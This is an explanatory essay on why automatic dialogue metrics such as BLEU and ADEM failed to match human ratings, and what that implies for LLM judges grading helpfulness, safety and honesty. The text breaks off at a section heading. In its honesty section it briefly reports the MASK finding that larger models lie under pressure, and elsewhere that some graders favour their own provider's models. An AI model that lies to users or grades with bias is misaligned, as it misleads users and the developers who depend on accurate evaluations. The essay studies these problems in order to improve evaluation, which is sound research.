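# What the failure of automatic dialogue metrics predicts for model-graded alignment evaluations

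## How automatic scores are made and checked against people

A dialogue metric is a program that scores the quality of a chatbot's reply, or of the chatbot as a whole, without a human. Researchers began using these programs on open-ended chatbots around 2011, first borrowing metrics from machine translation and later training small neural networks to imitate human raters. Many of these metrics looked good at first but failed in later tests. Since 2023, model graders have taken over much of the work. A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores or labels another model's output. AI developers use model graders to measure whether their systems are helpful, safe and honest, so a grader's errors mislead people about those systems. To judge whether the older failures give any reason to expect particular new ones, we need to know how each kind of score is produced and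 what it means for a score to agree with people.

### From a conversation to a number

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. A chatbot then replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Many dialogue metrics compare the chatbot's reply with one written by a human, called the reference reply. Here the reference is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in the chatbot's reply also occur in the reference, and it doesn't take the earlier conversation into account. The two replies have no words in common, so the chatbot scores 0 even though its reply is sensible.

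A model grader receives a prompt containing instructions, the conversation and the reply, and usually outputs text from which a program extracts a score. For the film reply, the instructions could be the ones Liu and colleagues gave their human volunteers, which were to rate the reply from 1 (not appropriate or sensible in context) to 5 (very reasonable). A competent grader would output a 4 or a 5. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reused instructions written for people across 20 datasets, adding only that the model must answer with one of the permitted labels and not explain.

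Other studies collected judgments differently. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed each grader two replies and asked which was better, then repeated the question with the order swapped. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, computed scores without generating text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so Narayanan averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighting each by its probability. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.3.

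### Why people are the yardstick, and why developers replace them

No formula defines a good reply, and people are the ones who read replies, so their ratings are the nearest thing to a definition of quality. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) call the average of human judgments the unbiased gold standard. They report that it cost about $0.15 for a crowdworker to rate one machine-written summary and about $0.40 to correct one. These costs add up when a developer has to evaluate thousands of outputs for every new version of a model.

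Expert judgment is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. The team also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives approximate ranges, taken from earlier literature rather than measured, for 1,000 evaluations: more than $1,000 and several days for people, $10 to $50 and hours for a model grader, and ten cents and a few minutes for BERTScore, an automatic metric.

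Automatic scores are also attractive because they are repeatable. A formula such as BLEU returns the same number for the same text every time. Model graders come fairly close. Han and Kim gave five graders about 500 pairs of replies three times, and each grader reached the same verdict all three times on between 81% and 100% of the pairs. That holds only while the model stays available, and Bavaresco and colleagues warn that a company may retrain or retire its model at any time, making later comparisons impossible. Human evaluations are also hard to repeat. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), from a project in which laboratories repeat one another's human evaluations, attributes much of the difficulty to ill-defined criteria and poorly trained annotators.

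### The agreement statistics

Validation means checking a metric or grader against human labels before relying on it. The right statistic depends on the type of label. For graded ratings, researchers usually use a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. For each reply, the calculation multiplies the human rating's distance from the human average by the metric score's distance from the metric average. These products add up to 200. The largest total possible for scores with this much spread is about 224, and dividing 200 by that gives 0.89. The correlation is below 1 because the last reply's score lies off the line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks, and here it is 1 because the metric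 puts all five replies in the same order as people do.

For yes-or-no labels, suppose a person reads 100 replies and finds 10 unsafe. A grader flags 12 replies, 6 of them unsafe and 6 safe. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: 6 correct flags plus 84 correct passes, or 90%. Precision is the share of the grader's flags that are right, 6 of 12, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of safe replies that the grader flags, 6 of 90, or about 7%.

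Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the person labels 10% of replies unsafe and the grader labels 12% unsafe, independent choices would match on "unsafe" for 1.2% of replies and on "safe" for 79.2%, so chance agreement is 80.4%. The observed agreement is 90%. Kappa divides the gain over chance, 9.6 percentage points, by the largest possible gain, 19.6 points, which gives 0.49.

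Kappa is useful because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. If 90% of a test set is labeled "safe", a grader that outputs "safe" for everything is 90% accurate, but its kappa is 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticizes the use of accuracy on safety test sets for this reason, since one label usually dominates them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 model graders on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preference labels. There, a grader with "85% agreement" has a kappa of only about 0.48. Those two numbers imply that chance alone would yield about 71% agreement.

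When one label is very rare, kappa can fall towards zero even though two raters agree on nearly every item, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement. Precision also falls when unsafe replies are rarer. If the same grader, with the same 60% catch rate and the same false positive rate, scores 1,000 replies of which only 10 are unsafe, it will flag 6 unsafe replies and 66 safe ones, and its precision will drop from 50% to 8%.

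Whichever of these statistics is used, the choice of human raters can decide the result. Narayanan took 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated, and compared one grader with each panel. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of the panel's, so they were not guessing. But their ratings varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, and the experts' average predicted them no better than the grader did. In Bavaresco and colleagues' graded datasets, by contrast, all the models tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts. There seems to be no general rule about which people a grader will resemble, so an agreement figure means little unless the panel is identified.

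### Reply by reply, or chatbot by chatbot

Item-level agreement is how well automatic scores match human scores on individual replies. System-level agreement is how well each chatbot's average automatic score matches its average human score. A metric can have strong agreement at one level and none at the other. In this invented example, three chatbots answer the same four prompts, and each cell shows a human rating from 1 to 5 followed by a metric's score from 0 to 100.

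| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1 / 70 | 5 / 70 | 1 / 10 | 4 / 10 | 2.75 / 40 |
| Chatbot B | 5 / 80 | 1 / 80 | 5 / 20 | 1 / 20 | 3.00 / 50 |
| Chatbot C | 1 / 90 | 5 / 90 | 2 / 30 | 5 / 30 | 3.25 / 60 |

The models' average automatic and human scores rise together, so the system-level correlation is exactly 1. Across the twelve individual replies, the Pearson correlation is 0.03. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out another convention, which is to correlate the models' scores within each prompt and then average the correlations over prompts. Here that gives 0.12. Either way, the metric is nearly useless for telling a good reply from a bad one, and its errors happen to cancel in the averages.

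Agreement between a metric and people is weak evidence when it rests on only a few systems. Three chatbots can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that ranks them at random will get the right order a sixth of the time. The spread between the systems' scores also matters. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that the correlation between human judgments and ROUGE-1, an overlap metric for summaries, falls to nearly 0 when the systems being compared score close together. Developers face this situation when they choose between two versions of one model.

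Chaganty and colleagues found this split in real data. They scored answers from question-answering systems with ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1, and also had people judge them. The average scores agreed well across systems, but the correlation on individual answers from one system was 0.31. Of 304 distinct answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, 285 were correct, a precision of 94%. But 815 of the 1,100 correct answers scored below 0.5, so a low score was weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

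Some model graders also rank systems much as people do despite agreeing poorly with them on individual pairs of replies, but others don't. Han and Kim had five model graders judge 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 with the human votes, but ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a ranking correlation of 0.22. Han and Kim had preregistered the hypothesis that rankings would hold up despite low agreement on individual pairs, but it failed across the five graders. The low kappas are probably partly due to the human votes, since each label is a single user's vote.

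The level at which a grader must agree with people depends on its use. A developer who only wants to know which of several chatbots is best can tolerate noisy individual scores. A developer who uses the grader to block unsafe replies, or trains a model on its scores, needs it to be right about each reply. For a safety report, even a perfect ranking may not be enough, because a grader that doubles every model's count of violations still ranks the models correctly but gets every violation rate wrong.

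### Helpfulness, safety and honesty as things to grade

The three properties come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless." They acknowledged that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective.

They define helpfulness as making a clear, concise attempt at the task and asking for any missing details. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) also tells human raters that the reply should follow the user's intention, and that in borderline cases they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. When the criteria conflict, raters should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output, unless the other is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject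 is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. A grader that scores overall quality has to apply some rule of this kind, even if its prompt doesn't contain one.

Safety most often means harmlessness, meaning that a model avoids abusive or discriminatory language and doesn't help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues note that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, so a grading prompt has to define it. In the prompt from *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which is typical in form, the grader receives the user's request and the model's response and returns a number from 0, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 3, for clear and useful help with harmful conduct. The prompt includes an instruction not to count harmful content in the request against the response. Developers also use "safety" in another sense. Anthropic's January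 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists "broadly safe" first and uses it to mean that a model does not undermine human oversight of AI, which is harder to grade from a single answer than abusive language is.

Graders can easily mistake accuracy for honesty. Askell and colleagues ask an honest model to give accurate information, to express confidence that matches the facts (a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time), and to be candid about what it can do. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure accuracy by comparing a model's beliefs with the facts, and honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs. They define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and a lie as a statement that differs from that belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. Across 27 models, those trained with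 more compute tended to be more accurate (a Spearman correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A grader that checks facts would therefore have overrated the larger models' honesty. To detect a lie, Ren and colleagues had to question each model twice, under pressure and in neutral terms, and compare the answers.

### When an old failure predicts a new one

Inferring anything about model graders from dialogue metrics means arguing by analogy, which is easy to do badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Dialogue metrics and model graders also have features in common, since both are automatic, both produce numbers, and researchers defend both with correlations, but none of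 these similarities explains why a metric failed.

In her 1966 account of analogy, the philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally related to the feature one wants to carry over, and that there be no known essential difference between the cases. This is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and rightly predicted from them that pointed rods would attract lightning, though no causal link was known. Paul Bartha's later, looser version requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the one being carried over, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case.

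An old metric's failure predicts a failure in model grading only if its cause is still present. BLEU gave the Turing reply 0 because it compared the reply with a single human reply, though many others would have been acceptable. A model grader that receives the conversation and no reference reply doesn't make that comparison, so BLEU's failure is no reason to expect the grader to make the same mistake. Chaganty and colleagues recall a different failure, in which developers tuned some summarisation systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but people saw hardly any improvement. The cause was optimising for a score that tracks quality imperfectly, which still happens whenever a developer trains a model against an imperfect grader.

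If a cause of the older metrics' failure is absent from model grading, that removes one reason to doubt the grades, but model graders can have faults of their own. Three of Han and Kim's five graders, for example, favoured systems from their own provider more than human voters did, which a word-overlap formula could not do. A shared symptom also doesn't establish a shared cause. Both BLEU and Han and Kim's graders had low agreement with people on individual items, but BLEU's low agreement came largely from using a single reference reply, while much of the graders' may come from using a single human vote for each label.

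## 2002 to 2017: BLEU is borrowed from translation and tested on conversation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translations. It worked well enough that much of the field came to rely on it. When researchers began training chatbots on social media conversations around 2011, they adopted BLEU along with translation methods, and only later measured how well it matched people's ratings of chatbot replies.

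### How BLEU works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the n-grams in a system's output that also occur in a human-written reference. The formula clips the counts, so an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the output is "film film film film" and the reference contains "film" once, only one of the four words counts as a match and p₁ is 1/4.

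Precision alone would favour very short outputs, because a single safe word could score 100%. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. With n-grams of up to N words, the whole score is:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The part after BP is a geometric mean, so a single precision of zero makes the score zero. Most researchers set N to 4. They also add up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, so one sentence without a matching four-word run has little effect on the score. Papineni and colleagues designed the metric for several references per sentence. A match with any of them counts, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the output.

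Suppose a friend asks, "Do you fancy a film tonight?" and the only reference reply is "I would love to see a film tonight", which has eight words. BLEU-2, which uses single words and word pairs, scores three other replies as follows.

| Reply | Matching words | Matching pairs | Geometric mean | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would love to see it | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
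| I would hate to see a film tonight | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Sorry, too tired | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

In the first row, 5/6 times 4/5 is 2/3, and the square root of 2/3 is 0.82. The reply is two words shorter than the reference, so the penalty is e^(1 − 8/6), or 0.72. Multiplying 0.82 by 0.72 gives a score of 0.59.

All three replies make sense as answers to the question, but the one that means the opposite of the reference scores highest, because its one changed word breaks only two of its seven word pairs. Longer n-grams don't fix this, since the first two replies score 0.54 and 0.59 on BLEU-4. "Great, I love that idea" shares two words with the reference but no pair, so its BLEU-2 is 0. With "Sorry, too tired tonight" as a second reference, "Sorry, too tired" would have scored 0.72 instead of 0.

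### Success and doubts in translation

These weaknesses matter less in translation. The source sentence determines most of what the output has to contain, so two good translations usually share many words. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) reports that Papineni and colleagues' own validation found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and human judgments across five systems. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck, but it is agreement only about whole systems, not individual translations.

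By 2006 translation researchers routinely reported a higher BLEU score as proof of a better system. That year Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

Their argument against sufficiency starts from the fact that BLEU counts matching n-grams regardless of where they appear in the sentence. One of their examples is a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami, which shares 10 word pairs with the references. Cutting the sentence wherever a pair fails to match leaves 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways without losing a match. One of these arrangements begins "which will he was, when taken". Words that match nothing can also be replaced, so "when" and "taken" could become "black"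 and "helicopters" without lowering the score. For some sentences from a leading system of the time, more than 10⁷³ rearrangements would score the same.

Real systems don't deliberately shuffle sentences, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also looked for failures in practice. In the US government's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. They also compared BLEU scores with the judges' ratings of how much of the meaning each translation preserved. R², the square of the Pearson correlation, was 0.87 for six entries and 0.14 when they included a seventh.

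The six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. The judges preferred the seventh, in which English speakers had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result. BLEU gave no credit for its synonyms, such as "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". In a second comparison, BLEU also placed Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, below a statistical system that Callison-Burch and colleagues had deliberately trained on too little data. Three judges rated Systran's output far higher than its BLEU score implied.

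"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but advised against using it to compare systems built on very different principles. If model graders have the same limitation, a grader validated on a family of similar models should become less reliable when a differently built model joins the comparison.

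### Chatbots inherit the metric

Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, treated conversation as a translation problem. They trained a system on pairs of Twitter posts and replies to "translate" a new post into a reply, and they took BLEU from translation to evaluate it. Human judges preferred this approach to one that searched for an existing reply, and BLEU ranked the two in the same order. The judges also preferred the translation system's reply to the real human one in 15% of cases. But Ritter and colleagues found that replying was harder to learn than translating, partly because a post has a wider range of possible replies than a sentence has translations. This wider range also makes replies harder to score with BLEU.

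Four years later, in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce the problem by collecting more references. For each of the 2,114 short Twitter conversations in their test set, they searched 29 million others for replies to similar messages, and people rated how well the 15 best candidates fitted. Replies with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 became additional references, bringing the average to 3.58 references per conversation.

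Even so, the scores were low. Sordoni and colleagues held out one human-written reference at a time and scored it against the others, as if a chatbot had produced it. These human replies scored only 6.08 on a scale from 0 to 100, because people answer the same message in different words. A translation-style chatbot scored 3.21, and randomly chosen replies scored 0.33. The seven translation entries in Callison-Burch and colleagues' plots scored between 38 and 52 on the same scale.

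The three scores were still in the right order, and a further test also supported BLEU. For seven pairs of systems, Sordoni and colleagues showed people both systems' replies to each message and asked which was better. In every pair, the majority preferred the system with the higher BLEU score, even when the margin was only 1.5 percentage points. This is evidence that BLEU can rank chatbots, but the conditions were favourable. In six of the seven pairs, both systems chose from the same list of candidate replies, and Sordoni and colleagues had tuned their systems to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues had considered the metric safe under similar conditions.

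### The arithmetic of many acceptable replies

A metric can do well in Sordoni and colleagues' test and still be nearly useless for judging single replies. Suppose, for example, that a message has 50 acceptable replies with no words in common, and the reference writer picks one at random. Half of a chatbot's replies are random picks from the same 50, and the other half are unacceptable and never match the reference. An acceptable reply then matches the reference only 2% of the time.

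In this case, matching the reference picks out only acceptable replies but misses nearly all of them. The correlation between matching and being acceptable is 0.10. Using four different references would take four times the work and raise it only to 0.20. If the message had only two acceptable replies, a single reference would give a correlation of 0.58. The number of acceptable replies matters more than the details of the formula, which is why BLEU could be useful in translation and fail in conversation.

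Average scores are more reliable than scores for single replies. If 60% of one chatbot's replies are acceptable and 40% of another's are, they would average about 24 and 16 matches on 2,000 messages, and chance would reverse their order roughly one time in ten. On 20,000 messages they would average 240 and 160 matches, and a reversal would be very unlikely.

BLEU can be relied on to rank two chatbots correctly only if an acceptable reply from either is equally likely to match the references, and this condition often fails. A chatbot whose phrasing happens to resemble the references will get more matches from the same number of good replies, and a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking more certain. This kind of difference in wording lowered the BLEU score of the human-edited translation of 2005.

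### deltaBLEU pays people to rate the references

Most of the same Microsoft researchers then changed the formula. In *deltaBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) kept all the replies the search program had found, including the bad ones, and had five people rate each. They converted the ratings to weights from −1 to +1. "I'm scared of the thunder", found in another Twitter conversation, got +0.5 as an answer to "play in the rain". "The weather in russia is very cool", from another conversation, got −0.7 as an answer to "aww, i can imagine their disappointment".

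Each matching n-gram then receives the highest weight among the references that contain it. Suppose the original reference in the film example has a weight of 1, and a second reference, the irrelevant reply "I hate the snow", has a weight of −0.7. In "I would hate to see a film tonight", seven words still count as 1 each, but "hate" now counts as −0.7. The word precision falls from 7/8 to 6.3/8, the pair precision stays at 5/7, and the score drops from 0.79 to 0.75. The correction is in the right direction but small, and it happens only if somebody has collected a bad reply that contains "hate".

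To test deltaBLEU, Galley and colleagues gathered about 126,000 human ratings of replies from seven systems. Taking two systems at a time, they compared the difference in each metric's scores with the difference in human ratings over blocks of 100 replies. With one reference per message, BLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the ratings. Adding highly rated references raised it to 0.34, but adding all the references lowered it to 0.32, because BLEU gives bad references the same weight as good ones. With all the references, deltaBLEU reached 0.48.

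That was a clear improvement, but the 0.48 correlation is for averages over 100 replies. Galley and colleagues chose blocks of that size because correlations rise as blocks grow, and they acknowledged caring more about whole test sets than single replies. The method also still requires human work. Developers can reuse a test set's rated references indefinitely, but people must rate the references for every new test set. Liu and colleagues thought such annotation was often infeasible, and most teams training chatbots at the time continued to score them against a single reference.

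### Liu and colleagues compare the metrics with readers' ratings

Liu and colleagues tested that practice in 2016 on two collections of conversations, one of Twitter chat and one of technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each and gathered five replies to each conversation. One was a random line from elsewhere in the data, used as a deliberately poor reply, and a person wrote another. Two programs each selected an existing reply, one by matching keywords and the other with a neural network. Another neural network, called HRED, composed the last reply word by word. This gave 100 replies per collection, spread fairly evenly from bad to good.

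Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest, then correlated each metric's scores with the average human rating of each reply. On Twitter, BLEU-2 had the highest Spearman correlation of any metric, at 0.36. On Ubuntu, its correlation was 0.04, and no metric's correlation was distinguishable from zero. When they split the raters randomly into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both collections.

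The 0.95 figure makes the metrics look somewhat worse than they should, because each group contained about a dozen people and averaging their ratings removes most individual quirks. Two individual raters agreed only moderately, with a median Cohen's kappa of about 0.55. The high figure still shows that the replies differed in quality and that readers could tell, so the metrics' low correlations can't be blamed on arbitrary human ratings.

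The sample was only 100 replies, however, so a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.23. The Ubuntu result therefore rules out a strong correlation but not a weak one. Liu and colleagues suggest that Ubuntu was harder because correct answers contain specific technical terms that the chatbots seldom produced, and because technical questions may allow even more varied replies.

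BLEU-4, the version that most dialogue papers used, gave only four replies a score above one billionth, because a chatbot's reply almost never shares a four-word run with a single reference. Its scores still correlated with the Twitter ratings at 0.34 because of smoothing, which adds a tiny constant so that a missing four-word match doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. With smoothing, BLEU-4 behaved like a noisy, scaled-down version of BLEU-2.

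#### Length and common words

Liu and colleagues also divided the Twitter replies by how much they differed in length from the reference reply. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average BLEU-1 score of 0.17, and the others averaged 0.10. BLEU-2 fell from 0.074 to 0.042, and METEOR, a translation metric that also accepts synonyms, fell from 0.24 to 0.21. Human ratings fell only from 2.66 to 2.57, a difference well within chance. Human readers had no reason to care about the reference's length, but BLEU depends on it through the brevity penalty for short replies and the extra unmatched words in long ones.

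Another check deleted punctuation and very common words such as "the" before scoring. This hardly affects what a reply is about, but it lowered BLEU-2's correlation with the Twitter ratings from 0.36 to 0.20. Part of the original correlation had come from matches between words that carry little meaning.

#### Metrics that compare meanings

The obvious remedy was to compare meanings instead of words. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Liu and colleagues tried three metrics based on embeddings. The first averages the embeddings of the words in the reply, does the same for the reference, and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. Vector extrema keeps only the most extreme value at each position in the list, taken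 across all the words in a text, which gives unusual words more influence.

On Twitter these metrics had correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 with the human ratings, and on Ubuntu between −0.14 and 0.09. One of their mistakes shows why the correlations were so low. A Twitter user wrote that they had never felt more sad. Another user asked why, and the first replied that it was a long story and asked if they really wanted to know it. The reference reply offered to listen. The proposed reply was "i know, i'm just so happy for you" with a row of exclamation marks, and the embedding metrics scored it highly. Liu and colleagues think this was because "happy" lies close to "welcome", a word in the reference, and because "i" occurs in both replies. The metrics captured the general topic of the words but not the reply's role in the conversation.

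Before looking at any human ratings, Liu and colleagues had used the same metrics to compare five chatbots. On Ubuntu, HRED scored 0.580 on the embedding average and a simpler neural network scored 0.130, each with a margin of error of 0.003. By the usual standards of research papers, that difference is highly significant. But the margin only describes how much the average would vary with another sample of conversations, not whether the metric measures quality. On single Ubuntu replies, the metric's correlation with quality was −0.14. HRED may well have been the better chatbot, but these scores weren't evidence of that. A narrow margin of error on a model grader's score can be misread in the same way, because running the grader on more outputs shrinks the margin without making any single judgment more accurate.

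### A leftover marker and a larger sample

A year later Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, found that the 0.36 correlation for BLEU-2 on Twitter depended on a marker left over from preparing the text for HRED. The marker appeared at the start of every utterance to show which speaker was talking. It counted as a word, so a reply and a reference that opened with the same real word now had a matching pair of words. When Lowe and colleagues deleted the markers and recalculated, BLEU-2's correlation fell to 0.07, and none of the word-overlap metrics had a correlation distinguishable from zero.

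They also collected a much larger set of ratings, covering 4,104 replies in 1,026 Twitter conversations, mainly to train ADEM, a metric that learned from human ratings. The data also allowed a better test of the old metrics. The table gives Spearman correlations from both papers between metric scores and human ratings of individual replies.

| Metric | Ubuntu, 100 replies (Liu) | Twitter, 100 replies (Liu) | Same Twitter replies, markers deleted (Lowe) | Twitter, 4,104 replies (Lowe) |
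|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

With this many replies, chance can shift a correlation by only about 0.03 in either direction, so BLEU's true correlation here was close to zero. Only one person rated each reply in the larger set, and the noise in single ratings lowers any correlation. That noise can't account for most of the gap, because ADEM reached a correlation of 0.43 on a held-out part of the same data.

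The errors are the kind that too few references would produce. Lowe and colleagues converted the metrics' scores to the human scale and looked at the 237 held-out replies that people had rated 4 or 5. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L each gave about 62% of them a score of 2 or less. These were typically short, natural answers, such as "because it's brilliant", that shared no words with the reference.

Comparing these figures directly with the 0.99 from translation would exaggerate the difference between the two tasks, because the 0.99 is for whole systems and the 0.04 is for single replies. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) reports that agreement on single sentences is low in translation too. For a like-for-like comparison, Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each of their four sources of replies (three chatbots and people) and correlated these averages with the average human ratings. The Pearson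 correlation was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4.

Four points are too few to establish much, and neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, the contrast with Sordoni and colleagues' seven correct rankings out of seven makes sense, because most of their pairs were variants of one system with a shared list of candidate replies. Lowe and colleagues' sources included two programs that copied existing human sentences, one that composed new sentences, and people writing their own replies, so good replies from some sources were more likely to resemble the reference than good replies from others. In the 2006 translation results, BLEU had likewise ranked similar systems well but not dissimilar ones.

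The episode with the markers also shows that validation can itself go wrong. Liu and colleagues were careful to compare each metric with human ratings, but they still published a figure several times too high because of a formatting detail. They were already sceptical of BLEU, so the error did not change their conclusion. A developer hoping to justify a metric could have taken 0.36 as modest support for it. Deleting such details and scoring the outputs again takes little effort, and the same test works equally well for a model grader.

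### Tasks with few acceptable replies

If BLEU fails mainly because a conversation allows many acceptable replies, it should do better where few replies are acceptable. Task-oriented dialogue systems, which book restaurants or answer questions about hotels, are one place to test this. Such a system often decides first what to say, in a code such as inform(food = Chinese). A separate program then turns the code into a sentence like "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant." This second step resembles translation because the code fixes the meaning.

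In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment much like Liu and colleagues'. They took 20 codes from each of two restaurant datasets, DSTC2 and Restaurants, and had people rate five sentences for each code. They concluded that automatic metrics correlate better with human ratings in task-oriented dialogue than in open conversation. METEOR's correlations support this conclusion, with Spearman values of 0.30 and 0.35 on the two datasets and Pearson values of 0.58 and 0.49.

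The results for BLEU are less clear. On DSTC2, BLEU-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with the ratings but a Spearman correlation of −0.32. On Restaurants the values were 0.17 and 0.09. The DSTC2 values suggest that BLEU could separate a few bad sentences from the rest but could not rank the rest. Most of the sentences had the top rating of 5, so there were few differences to rank. One sentence in five was also identical to the reference, so it automatically got a perfect BLEU score, and people presumably rated it highly. These sentences would raise the Pearson correlation without showing that BLEU can assess sentences that differ from the reference.

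Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative values to DSTC2 having only one reference per code, while Restaurants has two. This fits the earlier deltaBLEU findings on additional references. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, and BLEU's Spearman correlations on Restaurants were still too close to zero to count as agreement.

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017), a larger study of the same kind of task, had more discouraging results. It compared metrics with human ratings on three datasets of restaurant and hotel information. People rated each sentence for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The Spearman correlations for BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 were between 0.05 and 0.23. Most were statistically significant, but they were too weak for BLEU to be of much use in judging a single sentence. The correlations tended to be lowest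 for overall quality, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

A narrow task helps word-overlap metrics less than its smaller number of acceptable replies would suggest. One reason is that the references can be poor. *Data-driven Natural Language Generation* (2017) argues that these metrics rest on assumptions about human-written references that often don't hold, especially when crowdworkers wrote them. Galley and colleagues had seen this problem on Twitter, where some real replies lost their good ratings when more people judged them. Another reason is that once a task becomes easy, as it had in Sharma and colleagues' datasets, the remaining differences between sentences are too small for these metrics to detect.

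Some model graders also work from a reference answer. BLEU's record suggests they should be most reliable on questions with few correct answers and least reliable on open-ended requests, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. A capable grader can recognise a paraphrase, which removes part of the problem, but "Sorry, too tired" is not a paraphrase of "I would love to see a film tonight". To score that reply fairly, a grader has to judge it against the question and treat the reference as one example of a good answer.

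## 2017 to 2019: a metric trained on human ratings

BLEU's designers decided in advance that a good reply shares words with a reference, which is often false in conversation. Lowe and colleagues tried to avoid such assumptions by training a neural network, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), to predict human ratings. ADEM was a learned metric, meaning that its scoring rule came from data. Their paper won an award at a leading language technology conference in 2017. Two years later Ryan Lowe, one of its two lead authors, reassessed it on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers criticise their own past papers. He knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system.

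### How ADEM turns a reply into a score

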